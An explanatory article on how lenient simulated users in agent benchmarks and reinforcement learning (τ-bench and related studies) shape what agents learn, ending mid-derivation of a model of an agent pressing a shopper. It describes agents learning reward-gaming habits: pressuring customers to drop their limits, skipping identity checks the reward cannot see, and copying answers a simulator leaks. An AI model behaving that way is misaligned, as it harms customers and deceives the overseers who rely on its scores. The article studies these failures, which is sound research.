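# Lenient simulated users in agent training and the behaviour they reward

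## What is a simulated user, and why are agents trained against one?

A simulated user is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation with another AI system, called the agent. The agent answers the user and can usually call tools, which are functions that do things such as look up an order or issue a refund. Developers use simulated users both to test finished agents and to train agents by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

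In training, the simulated user's replies help determine which of the agent's attempts score well, so the simulated user's habits can shape the agent's behaviour. One such habit is leniency, which means making the agent's task easier than a real user would. A lenient simulated user might state everything it wants in its first message, or accept a product that doesn't fit. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) summarises recent benchmarks as showing that simulated users are too verbose, too uniformly polite, too patient and too cooperative.

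### One conversation from start to score

Much of the work on simulated users builds on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark from Sierra, a company that deploys customer-service agents. The benchmark has a retail domain and an airline domain, each with a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a document of rules that the agent must follow. *τ-bench* calls this document a policy, but "service rules" is clearer because reinforcement learning researchers use "policy" to mean a model's trained behaviour.

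In an invented task in the style of the retail domain, a shopper has received a pair of headphones and wants to exchange them for a noise-cancelling pair costing at most $100. The shop has only one noise-cancelling pair, at $110, and a $90 pair without noise cancelling. The shopper wants the money back if neither pair meets both conditions, so the correct outcome is a refund.

1. A program loads a fresh copy of the shop's database and gives each model a different text. The simulated user gets the hidden goal: the instructions, facts and limits that the agent never sees. Here these are the shopper's name and email address, the wish for noise cancelling, the $100 ceiling and the fallback to a refund. The agent gets the service rules and descriptions of its tools.
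2. The two models take turns. The simulated user opens by asking to exchange some headphones. The agent asks for an email address, or for a name and zip code, and looks up the account. The retail rules require this identity check at the start, even if the shopper has already supplied a user ID.
3. The agent asks what the replacement should have, searches the catalogue and reports the $110 pair. The simulated user replies that this is over its limit and asks for a refund.
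4. The agent lists the details of the return, including where the refund will go, and waits for an explicit yes, which the rules also demand. Then it calls the return tool.
5. The simulated user emits a stop marker, a fixed string that ends the conversation, and the program computes a reward, a number that rates the attempt.

One run of this kind is an episode, or rollout, and the record of it is a trajectory.

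Later versions changed the domains more than the procedure. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated user also has tools. It can switch off airplane mode on a mock phone or reseat the SIM card, and the agent has to talk it through the repair. In March 2026 Sierra released a third version, *𝜏³-Bench*, which added a banking domain and voice calls in which the simulated caller interrupts. Its designers can set how patient the caller is. Researchers also use the benchmarks to evaluate the agents they train. *MUA-RL* (2025), a reinforcement learning method for tool-using agents that talk to users, reports scores on the first two versions.

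### What the simulated user's prompt contains

Most simulated users are ordinary chat models prompted to play a person, and are known as role-played simulators. Barres and colleagues print their prompt in full. The part that stays the same in every conversation requires the model to write one message at a time, paraphrase its instructions rather than copy them, and disclose information progressively, waiting for the agent to ask. The model must not invent information, and must treat anything the scenario leaves out as unknown. It emits the stop marker once the goal is met, and has two other markers for a transfer to another agent and for a scenario that has run out of instructions.

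The other part is the hidden goal, with separate fields for the reason for the call, what the user knows, what the user doesn't know, and how to behave. In one sample, a traveller wants two seats on a particular flight, will pay up to $500, and drops the second passenger if and only if the price is higher. A limit that the user should not give up, like this one, is called a constraint. In a retail sample, the shopper first asks to cancel an air purifier, then asks to cancel the whole order and get the refund on a gift card. If the gift card is impossible, the shopper drops the request altogether. The shopper is supposed to stay "polite, brief, and firm" throughout.

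Chen points out that such a prompt leaves no room for the user to lose interest in its goal, as a real customer might, because the τ-bench user stops when it has satisfied that goal. The air purifier shopper can end up refusing, but only because whoever wrote the task included the refusal in advance.

A simulated user doesn't always follow its prompt. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of a set of conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both user and agent, and count the places where the simulated user departed from its guidelines or instructions. They found such errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. They credit the lower telecom figure to the tools, which tie the user's replies to the state of the mock phone. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete (13%, 12% and 6% respectively) and benign otherwise.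 By that definition, a simulated user that reveals its whole goal at once commits at most a benign error, since the agent can still finish the task. The critical error rate therefore mostly reflects simulated users that make the task too hard, and is of little use for measuring leniency.

### What the reward measures

In τ-bench the reward depends on two checks. The first compares the database at the end of the conversation with how it should look after the correct actions. The second tests whether the agent gave the user any information the task required, such as a price the shopper had asked for. The program multiplies the two results, so the agent earns 1 only if it passes both. In the headphones task, the correct database shows a return on the right order, with the refund going to the right account. If the agent processes an exchange instead, the databases don't match and the reward is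 0, even if the conversation was pleasant.

Yao and colleagues describe a full reward as "necessary but not sufficient" for a good conversation. A database records what the agent changed, but may not record how. Barres and colleagues added other, optional criteria. A program can test a condition in the final state (such as whether the phone is connected), look for particular tool calls in the trajectory, or check a plain-language statement against the conversation. Each task uses only some of these criteria, and the telecom tasks use only the tests of the final state.

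Other training set-ups reward different things. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained general chat assistants, where there is no database to compare. Two language models read each conversation and the user's hidden intent, then scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average of their scores. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight training environments, including a version of τ-bench and a persuasion task. Persuasion has no correct answer to verify, so completion depends on whether the simulated user changes its attitude. This is an agreement reward, meaning one given when the simulated user buys, consents, changes its belief or reports that it is satisfied.

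### Why a model stands in for people

The usual reasons for training against a simulated user are that people are, in Chen's words, "expensive, slow, and hard to standardize". Barres and colleagues put the cost of a simulated user played by GPT-4.1 at about 6 cents per task. The τ-bench environment in *UserRL* has 500 training tasks. If an agent attempts each one eight times, a single pass takes 4,000 conversations, and the simulated user costs roughly $240. A person spending five minutes on each conversation would need more than 300 hours, and would have to start all eight attempts at a task with exactly the same knowledge and goals.

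The other reason is safety, which Suh and colleagues list alongside scale and cost. Agents make bad mistakes early in training, and giving a simulated customer false information or the wrong refund does not harm a real customer.

Recorded conversations with real customers can't respond to a new agent, though they may seem a cheaper option. A transcript contains only a customer's replies to an earlier agent, so if the agent in training asks a different question, nobody knows how that customer would have answered. Qian and colleagues similarly note that users shift their intent and constraints as a conversation goes on, and that datasets collected in advance cannot fully capture this.

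### The user as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is everything that responds to the actions of the model being trained. Barres and colleagues define the environment's state at any moment as the contents of the databases plus the conversation history. The agent sees only part of this state, namely the messages and the results of its own tool calls, and it cannot see the user's goal.

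A tool call changes the state by a fixed rule, but the effect of a message to the user depends on the simulated user's reply. Suh and colleagues therefore treat the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that determines which state follows from an action. Suppose the agent reports that the only noise-cancelling pair costs $110. If the user objects, the agent has to handle a disappointed shopper and a return. If the user takes the pair, the agent gets no practice in that situation. Suh and colleagues argue that role-played simulators give predictable replies, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, so an agent risks learning to handle only a narrow range of the conversations it will meet.

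An experiment in *τ²-Bench* indicates how much harder a simulated user can make a task. In one condition, agents had a written summary of the customer's problem and controlled the customer's phone themselves. When they had to work through a simulated user instead, success fell by 18% for GPT-4.1 and by 25% for o4-mini. Some of that drop comes from having to direct the user's actions rather than find out what the user wants, so it is only a rough guide to how much difficulty a hidden goal adds.

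### How training uses the reward

The learner in reinforcement learning is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions given what the model has seen so far. For a language model, the actions are the words it writes and the tool calls it makes. Training changes the model's weights to raise its average reward, without anyone labelling which messages were good. If the reward arrives only at the end, every message in a successful conversation gets some of the credit, including clumsy ones that did no harm and tricks that happened to work on that particular user.

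Suh and colleagues and Qian and colleagues both train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each attempt against other attempts at the same task. The agent plays one task several times, giving a group of trajectories with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$. The algorithm computes their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and gives each trajectory an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \eta}$$

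where $\eta$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Say the agent attempts the headphones task four times and succeeds once. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the words of the successful conversation more probable and those of the failures less so, with a cap on how much any one update gains from moving the probabilities. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the agent. Qian and colleagues also tried variants in which different turns of one conversation carry different rewards.

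### Four lenient shoppers

The headphones task has room for four kinds of leniency.

The first shopper says in its opening message that it wants noise cancelling for no more than $100, or else a refund. This is early disclosure, where the simulated user reveals parts of its hidden goal before the agent has asked for or earned them. The conversation can still end in the correct refund, but the agent didn't have to find out about the price limit, so an agent that never asks about one would have done just as well.

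Another simulated shopper states its preferences only when the agent asks, and then fails to apply them. The agent proposes the $90 pair, which has no noise cancelling, and the simulated user thanks it and confirms. Yao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the simulated user approved the wrong lamp without checking it. The end-state check would return 0 because the database now shows an exchange, but a reward based on the user's agreement would still credit the agent.

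The third kind is yielding, in which the user gives up a constraint because the agent pressed, without a new reason to do so. For example, the simulated user at first turns down the $110 pair, the agent remarks that it's only ten dollars more, and the user gives in, despite already knowing the price difference. By contrast, a shopper who learns that the old pair is unsafe to keep using, and that this is the only replacement, may have a good reason to spend more.

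In the last version, the shopper gets the right outcome. The agent skips the identity check and issues the refund, and the simulated user doesn't mention it. A real shopper might not object either, though some would wonder why the shop never asked who they were. The check protects other customers, because without it anyone who knows an order number could start a return on somebody else's purchase. The final database can still be identical to the one a careful agent would have left, in which case the end-state check gives full reward.

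## How lenient are simulated users compared with people, and why?

Measuring how lenient simulated users are requires people and simulators to attempt the same tasks with the same agent. τ-bench makes this fairly easy, because a person can read the hidden goal and type the customer's messages while the database, tools and reward stay the same. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Carnegie Mellon University, made this comparison on 165 of the benchmark's retail and airline tasks. "Sim2Real gap" is a robotics term for the difference between a simulation and the real world.

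The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read the instructions for a task, played the customer in a chat with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and rated the conversation in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, giving three human conversations per task and 495 in total. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. Eighteen were proprietary, nine were open-source, and four were models that their developers had fine-tuned to act as users or to write more like people.

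### The four dimensions and the User-Sim Index

The study compares the messages of people and simulators along four dimensions:

- Communication style (D1) includes the number of words per turn, the share of turns with three words or fewer, and the share with a "please", "thanks" or "sorry".
- Information pattern (D2) includes the length of the opening message, the number of identifiers per turn (order numbers, email addresses and so on), and the share of the user's words that fall in the first two turns.
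- Clarification (D3) covers expressions of uncertainty or certainty, and several kinds of question.
- Error reaction (D4) covers emotional language, accusations and changes of strategy.

A program computes these from word lists and search patterns. For each measure, it compares the simulator's value $s$ with the human value $h$ using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

$$\text{score} = 100 \cdot \frac{2\min(s, h)}{s + h}$$

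A simulator scores 100 on a measure when its value equals people's. People were polite in 15.3% of their turns and GPT-4o in 49.0%, so GPT-4o scores about 48 on politeness. A simulator that was polite in only 4.8% of its turns would get the same score, because the formula ignores which value is larger. A low score can therefore mean that a simulator is too difficult or too easy. Each dimension's score is the average of its measures' scores.

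Two more components complete the index. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five bins by difficulty, take the gap between the two success rates in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more tasks:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\hat{p}_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat{p}_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|$$

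Here $S_b$ is the set of tasks in bin $b$ and $N$ is the number of tasks. The other component, Eval, is 100 minus the average percentage-point difference between the model's survey ratings and people's ratings of the same conversations. The User-Sim Index (USI) is the average of all six:

$$\mathrm{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl(D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100\,(1 - \mathrm{ECE}) + \mathrm{Eval}\bigr)$$

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the lowest scored 46.9. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the groups of participants with one another, which serves as a realistic ceiling.

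DeepSeek-V3.1's communication style scored 45.1 against 87.4 for people, which accounts for about two-fifths of the 16.7-point gap. Survey ratings account for nearly a quarter. Calibration, which depends on whether the agent actually succeeded, accounts for about 4%, so the gap does not measure how much easier DeepSeek-V3.1 made the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration error of 0.081 was the same as the figure for people, yet its overall index of 60.3 was the fourth lowest of the 31.

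### What the simulators did differently

Some gaps in style are very large. GPT-4o wrote three words or fewer in 1.0% of its turns, while people did so in 29.0%. Short messages can make an agent's job harder because they leave more to interpret. Politeness is less clearly a form of leniency, since a customer can say "please" and still refuse a bad offer.

Differences in how much information users give are more direct evidence about early disclosure. UserLM-8b, one of the fine-tuned simulators, gave an average of 4.8 identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two turns, compared with 32% for people. The share of words is an imperfect measure, though, because it rises in shorter conversations even if the user reveals nothing early.

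One pair of transcripts shows how hard it is to separate style from disclosure. A customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and zip code. The person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent hit an authentication error and asked again. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same name and zip code in full sentences, and the agent found the order immediately. The simulator finished in three turns and the person in eight. Both had disclosed the same facts when the agent first tried to look up the order, although Zhou and colleagues present this as a contrast between terse and complete customers. At least some of the person's extra turns came from the agent's failed lookup.

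Differences in how users react to trouble bear more directly on leniency. People complained ("This is ridiculous... why can't you just waive the fees"), while GPT-4o more often changed course politely. Phrases such as "instead" or "on second thought" appeared in 19.1% of its turns, against 8.4% of people's. In one airline task, the agent told GPT-4o that the reservation it had named was for a different trip. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right reservation, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one in the meantime. A person in the same task, faced with the wrong booking, repeated "Wrong reservation".

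Not every model behaved this way. On the 50-task subset, GPT-5-mini changed course less often than people did (8% of turns against 12%) and used emotional words as often (1.3%). D4 is also a crude measure. It counts matching phrases in every user turn, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake, and "instead" will match a customer who is following a fallback in the instructions. The researchers acknowledge that D4 therefore doesn't show how users respond to a particular error, and that they haven't checked how often its matches are correct.

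Of the four kinds of leniency, the study directly measures only early disclosure. It doesn't record whether a user accepted the wrong product, gave up a price limit under pressure, or let the agent skip an identity check.

### How much easier the tasks became

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. It did worse with the four fine-tuned simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' poor instruction-following rather than to realism.

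Part of the 14-point difference comes from participants playing their parts badly rather than from leniency. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on 18 τ-bench retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and decided who was at fault in each. With people, they blamed the user for 62.2% of failures and the agent for 24.5%. With simulated users, they blamed the user for 40.0% and the agent for 48.9%. Some human mistakes are a fair test of an agent, since real customers also give the wrong order number. Others come only from the role-play, such as misreading the reason for the call, which a real customer is unlikely to do.

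Role-play could also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The participants had no money at stake, so they may have argued less than someone who had really paid for a broken air purifier. In the Carnegie Mellon study, the researchers also kept only the human conversations that passed a GPT-5 judge's check of role-play quality. On 51 conversations that one researcher had labelled by hand, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 acceptable ones. If it tended to reject messier customers, the remaining people would look tidier than the original group.

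Later audits of τ-bench found errors in its tasks. People and simulated users were compared on the same tasks, so a faulty task affects both, but the absolute success rates are less trustworthy. Participants' judgments of success also often differed from the benchmark's reward. They judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0, and judged 33% of those that earned a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Either the benchmark's check was wrong in many of these cases or the participants didn't notice what the agent had done to the database. To the extent that participants missed errors, people also accept wrong outcomes, and a faithful simulator would sometimes have to do so too.

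Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates with simulated users were too low on some tasks and too high on others. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time. The result for the hardest tasks is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers sorted tasks by simulated success rate, and the rate with people could not fall below zero. The drop on the moderate tasks doesn't have that problem, although each difficulty level contained just three tasks. Overall, the agent succeeded with 45.2% of American participants, against 50.0% of simulated users on the same 18 tasks.

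That difference of about five points is much smaller than the 14 points between people and the most favourable simulator at Carnegie Mellon, and changing the simulator alone can produce a gap of five points. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the user, on all 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They note that the newer model's training data may have included the benchmark.

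### Shoppers with a good and a bad recommender

A lenient simulated user might look realistic with a competent agent and unrealistic only with a bad one. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with clothing recommenders. They paid 897 people to shop by chat and collected 4,146 conversations. About 80% of the tasks went to a recommender with good search and a prompt to be helpful. The rest went to one with degraded search and a prompt to subtly misinterpret keywords, repeat questions the shopper had already answered, and offer irrelevant facts. Participants didn't know there were two recommenders. They shopped for their own tastes rather than playing an assigned customer, and afterwards reported how they had felt at each turn. They reported more frustration with the bad recommender than with the good one (0.16 against 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 against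 0.38).

The researchers then built three simulators from Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which told it to write briefly and allowed it to leave without buying anything. The second also received, at every turn, the three human conversations most similar to the current one. This is in-context learning, where examples go into the model's prompt and its weights don't change. The third was Gemini 2.5 Flash, fine-tuned on the human conversations. In the most demanding test, the two simulators that used human data had seen only conversations with the good recommender and then had to deal with the bad one.

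According to Meshi and Goldman's (2026) Google Research summary of *ConvApparel*, the prompted simulator mostly failed to adapt and stayed "unnaturally polite and patient". The other two became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. Meshi and colleagues compared the simulators with people using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For accepting recommendations, the distance from people was 0.201 for the prompted simulator, 0.102 for the one with examples and 0.015 for the fine-tuned one. Two random samples of human conversations with the good recommender differed by 0.095, so only the prompted simulator's distance is clearly larger than ordinary variation between groups of people.

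The fine-tuned simulator was still further from people than the prompted one in how often it greeted or thanked the recommender (0.177 against 0.068). Correcting how often a simulator says yes evidently does not necessarily correct how polite it is.

The study also trained a classifier to tell human conversations from simulated ones. The human-likeness score was the classifier's estimated probability that a conversation was human, and the simulators averaged 0.004. A much simpler classifier that looked only at words and pairs of words was 92% accurate, so the score largely reflects vocabulary and is weak evidence of whether a simulator is easy to please.

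Patience is also hard to measure. A language model scored the simulators' satisfaction and frustration by reading the transcripts. When the researchers compared the model's judgements with participants' own reports, the correlation was only about 0.17, and human readers did no better. People evidently don't write down much of their annoyance, so a polite transcript can come from an irritated customer. The findings on acceptance are more reliable because the model and human readers agreed on acceptance in about 81% of cases. Meshi and colleagues did not train a recommender against any of the simulators, and they leave open how realistic a simulator must be for training.

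### Proposed causes of leniency

The most common explanation is that role-played simulators are chat models trained to be helpful assistants. Meshi and Goldman say it is unsurprising that such models play "imperfect, easily frustrated human users" badly, but their experiments don't isolate assistant training as the cause. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues from earlier studies that simulators inherit sycophancy and low diversity from this training, and recommends base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

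If leniency were just a failure of acting ability, better models should make better users. Zhou and colleagues compared each simulator's index with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from people's votes between chatbot answers. The relationship was reliable only for the GPT models. Three scores from each of the large families show the pattern:

| Family | Earlier model | Later model | Later still |
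|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5-turbo: 62.1 | GPT-4o: 71.2 | GPT-5.1: 73.5 |
| Claude | Claude 3 Haiku: 61.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 66.0 | Claude Opus 4: 59.2 |
| Gemini | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 74.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 61.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 61.7 |

So developers can't count on a stronger model to give them a more faithful user. Better assistants don't always make worse users, though, since the GPT family's scores improved. A Chatbot Arena rating reflects both a model's general ability and how much people like it as an assistant, and a comparison across models can't separate the two.

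*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) studies the suspected cause, assistant bias, using a role vector, which is a direction in a model's internal activations associated with playing a particular role. The traits it defines include "sycophantic", "patient", "explicit" and "complete". An explicit and complete simulated user would tend to reveal its goal early, and a patient one would put up with a poor agent for longer. If assistant training is the cause, the ConvApparel results suggest that prompting can partly override its effect. Adding three human conversations to the prompt halved the gap between the simulator and people on accepting recommendations, without changing the simulator's weights.

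Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to, is a narrower version of the same explanation. It predicts that a simulated user will go along with the agent's mistakes. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) asserts that simulators do this unless developers calibrate them, citing research on sycophancy in language models generally. The survey ratings in the Carnegie Mellon study only partly fit this explanation. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than people did, by 1.11 points on a three-option scale, and was more willing to use it again. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, where a model that flattered the agent would have been generous too. Rating a finished conversation differs from playing the customer, so these ratings don't settle how a simulator behaves when the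 agent makes a mistake mid-conversation. Chen also rejects the idea that simulators are too nice in general, and attributes the problem to their inability to represent customers who become less willing to buy.

A role-played simulator also has its entire goal in its prompt from the start, whereas a person may still be working out what they want. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a real user setting up a voice assistant who asked for a female voice, accepted a Colombian one, reported problems with it, and then asked for a Mexican voice and faster speech. The simulated user asked for the later choice as soon as voices came up, so the agent never had to handle a change of mind. Telling the simulator to reveal its goal gradually only partly helps. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that a cooperative simulator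 tends to treat a generic question, such as whether it has anything to add, as a cue to reveal the next part of its goal. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for personalised agents, keeps the user's preferences out of the simulator's prompt so that it can't leak them.

Having the goal written out plausibly explains part of the early disclosure, but not all of it. The participants at Carnegie Mellon also had the full instructions in front of them, and they still put a smaller share of their words into the opening turns than GPT-5-mini did. Written goals could explain why role-players and simulators both differ from customers with real needs, but an experiment with role-players can't detect that difference. They don't explain patience well, because the prompted shopper in ConvApparel was patient with the bad recommender even though it had no detailed goal, only an instruction to find something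 like footwear that suited its own preferences.

The last proposed cause is low variability. One model with one prompt usually plays every customer, and Zhou and colleagues describe the result as stylistically uniform. Human users vary enough to change the agent's results. In the *Lost in Simulation* experiment, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among the African American Vernacular English speakers aged 55 or over, the rate was 33.4%. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulator a typical first name and a home city in India, Kenya or Nigeria, they saw no apparent difference in its writing. The match between simulated and real success rates improved for India, barely changed for Nigeria and got worse for Kenya.

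Uniformity would explain why an agent rarely meets a difficult customer in simulation, but not why the typical simulated customer is easier than the typical person. A simulator that always behaved like an average participant would never be unusually difficult, but it should still give the agent a success rate near 63.6%. Most of the general-purpose simulators produced higher rates, so they must also be easier on average, and a wider range of names and personalities would not necessarily correct this.

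## How does a lenient user change what training rewards?

A lenient simulated user used only for testing makes the agent's score too high or too low but doesn't change the agent. In training, the agent learns whatever behaviour earns reward. What it learns depends on both the kind of leniency and the kind of reward. The same fault in the simulator can lead the agent to learn a bad habit under one reward and to become more careful under another.

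Most of the training set-ups described so far use one of three rewards. One is τ-bench's end-state check, in which the correct final database depends on what the user wanted at the start, even if the user later agrees to something else. Yao and colleagues wrote each hidden goal so that only one final database would satisfy it, and ran more than 40 trial conversations on every retail task to find ambiguous instructions.

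Scoring the final answer works similarly when there is no database. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, a paper from Fudan University, trained agents to work on documents and maths problems with a simulated user. The agents received a reward only at the end, based on how closely the last document matched a reference text or whether the last answer was correct. An agreement reward, by contrast, depends on the simulated user's response.

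### Four leniencies under three rewards

The table gives the predicted effect of each combination on the agent's behaviour. The predictions follow from the definitions of the rewards, not from results with trained agents.

| Leniency | End-state check | Score of the final answer | Agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early disclosure | No effect on asking questions, because the agent succeeds without them | No effect on asking; reinforces copying if the user leaks the answer | No effect on asking; reinforces making an offer at once |
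| Accepting errors | Penalises the wrong action, but gives no practice in correcting it | Penalises the wrong answer, but gives no practice in revising it | Reinforces wrong offers as much as right ones |
| Yielding | Usually penalises pressing, because the final database is wrong | Penalises pressing if the lost constraint affects the answer | Reinforces pressing |
| Silence on broken rules | No effect on skipped steps that leave the database unchanged; penalises other violations | No effect unless the violation changes the answer | Reinforces violations that get a "yes" sooner |

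Rewards differ most when the simulated user yields. Suppose the agent in the headphones task talks the shopper into the $110 pair. An agreement reward credits the sale, so training makes pushy messages more likely. The end-state check returns 0 because the correct outcome is a refund, so training makes them less likely. Barres and colleagues count it as a critical error when a simulated user states an intent that contradicts its goal.

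The end-state check can also penalise an agent that did nothing wrong. If the simulated shopper gives up its price limit as soon as the agent mentions the $110 pair, an honest description of the stock leads to a reward of 0. An agent trained on enough of these conversations could learn to stop mentioning alternatives.

An agent that presses the customer to back down can still pass a check of the final database state, because the correct outcome sometimes requires the customer to back down. In one τ-bench airline task, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight, which the service rules forbid, and the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking. If the simulated customer drops its demand at the first refusal, the agent can easily reach the correct database but gets no practice with a customer who keeps arguing.

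An end-state check is harsher when the simulated user accepts errors, because a shopper who approves the wrong lamp without looking gives the agent no chance to fix the order. Yao and colleagues read 36 failed retail conversations in which the agent was at fault. In 55% of them, the agent had entered a wrong detail in a tool call or told the user something wrong or incomplete, and an attentive user could have caught some of those mistakes. They also argue that real customers vary in skill and that agents have to cope with the careless ones. If so, the harsher training may be useful.

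The Fudan paper's explanation of this problem doesn't match the reward it uses. In its example, an agent proposes a badly flawed edit to a document and a simulated user accepts it with a compliment. The paper concludes that the agent learns to exploit the user's permissiveness. But the reward compares the final document with a reference text, so the flawed edit still scores badly whatever the user says. The acceptance does harm by ending the conversation before the agent has to revise its work, so the agent loses practice but isn't rewarded for deceiving the user. The paper's description would be right if the reward were based on the user's agreement.

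Early disclosure can do more damage in the same set-up, because the simulated user's prompt contains the reference answer. If the user reveals it, the agent can copy it and get full marks without solving the task.

A simulated user's silence about broken rules matters most where the reward can't detect the violation, as with the skipped identity check. When Yao and colleagues removed the service rules from GPT-4o's prompt, its success rate fell by 22.4 percentage points in the airline domain, where the rules are more complicated, but by only 4.4 in the retail domain. So in retail an agent can earn most of its reward without having read the rules.

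One remedy is to build the rules into the database. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a Baidu system that generates training tasks for agents, turns written rules into database constraints, so the database rejects a forbidden change whether or not the user objects. This suits rules about what the agent may record, such as a ban on exchanging the same order twice, but is less obviously suited to rules about the conversation itself, such as waiting for the user to say "yes".

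Rewards from language-model judges are hard to classify. Suh and colleagues' judges saw the user's hidden intent, so they could detect that a happy customer had the wrong product. They also saw the customer's thanks, which might raise the score. Zeng and colleagues warn that agents trained on judges' scores may learn to produce convincing conversations without making the right change to the database, though they base this on earlier work and don't test it themselves.

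### When every attempt succeeds

The "no effect" entries in the table depend on how GRPO compares attempts. An attempt's advantage is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's mean. Suppose the agent tries the headphones task eight times with a simulated shopper that states its price limit only when asked. In three attempts the agent asks and issues the correct refund, which earns a reward of 1. In the other five it doesn't ask and exchanges the headphones for the $110 pair. The shopper doesn't object, and the reward is 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to ask about price, but it also makes everything else the agent wrote in those three conversations more likely.

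Now suppose the shopper states its limit in the opening message of all eight attempts, and the agent issues the refund every time. The rewards are identical, so every advantage is 0. Even if the agent asked a careful question in some attempts, training does not encourage it.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls a group like this a "silent group". If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, a group of eight is silent with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. This probability is under 2% when $p$ is 0.6 and about 66% when $p$ is 0.95. A simulator that makes tasks much easier can therefore leave the agent little to learn from most of them.

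Silent groups, in which every reward is identical, are common enough in practice to matter. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, found them in 15.75% of its GRPO groups. Because that task is different, the figure doesn't show how often they would occur with simulated users.

*DAPO* (2025), a modified training method, samples extra prompts and discards those on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. This removed silent groups from the image-quality training but required 1.87 times as many sampled attempts. It wouldn't teach an agent to ask questions, because the filter discards tasks that the simulated user has made too easy along with those the agent has mastered, leaving tasks that the agent sometimes fails for other reasons. Scoring each attempt against a fixed number instead of the group's mean would produce an update from a silent group, but it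 would reinforce attempts without a question as strongly as those with one.

Training can fail to favour asking questions even when some attempts in a group ask them. Suppose the agent asks about price in four of eight attempts, the shopper discloses the limit in all eight, and one attempt of each kind fails because of a mistyped order number. Each of the six successes gets an advantage of about +0.58, and each of the two failures gets about −1.73. The advantages sum to zero across the four attempts with a question and across the four without. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this more generally. GRPO gives all correct responses in a group the same advantage, so it doesn't favour any particular division of the model's probability among them.

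Whether the agent keeps asking questions then depends on other factors. Some versions of GRPO penalize moving away from a fixed reference model, which would help preserve a habit of asking that the agent had before training. But each question adds a turn in which something can go wrong, and if attempts with questions fail slightly more often, training will gradually remove the questions.

### What pressing is worth

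Unlike asking, pressing can earn the agent more reward when the user is lenient. In an example with the headphones shopper, an agreement reward and invented numbers, the agent earns 1 if the shopper buys the $110 pair, 0.4 if it issues a refund, and 0 if the shopper leaves without either. It can refund at once, or press up to four times and then issue a refund if the shopper is still there.

Let $y$ be the probability that the shopper yields to each push and $l$ the probability that it leaves. It stays and keeps refusing with probability $s = 1 - y - l$. The average reward for pressing is

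$$V = y\,(1 + s + s^2 + s^3) + 0.4\,s^4$$

The bracket sums the probabilities of reaching each of the four pushes, and the last term is the refund for a shopper who resists all four.

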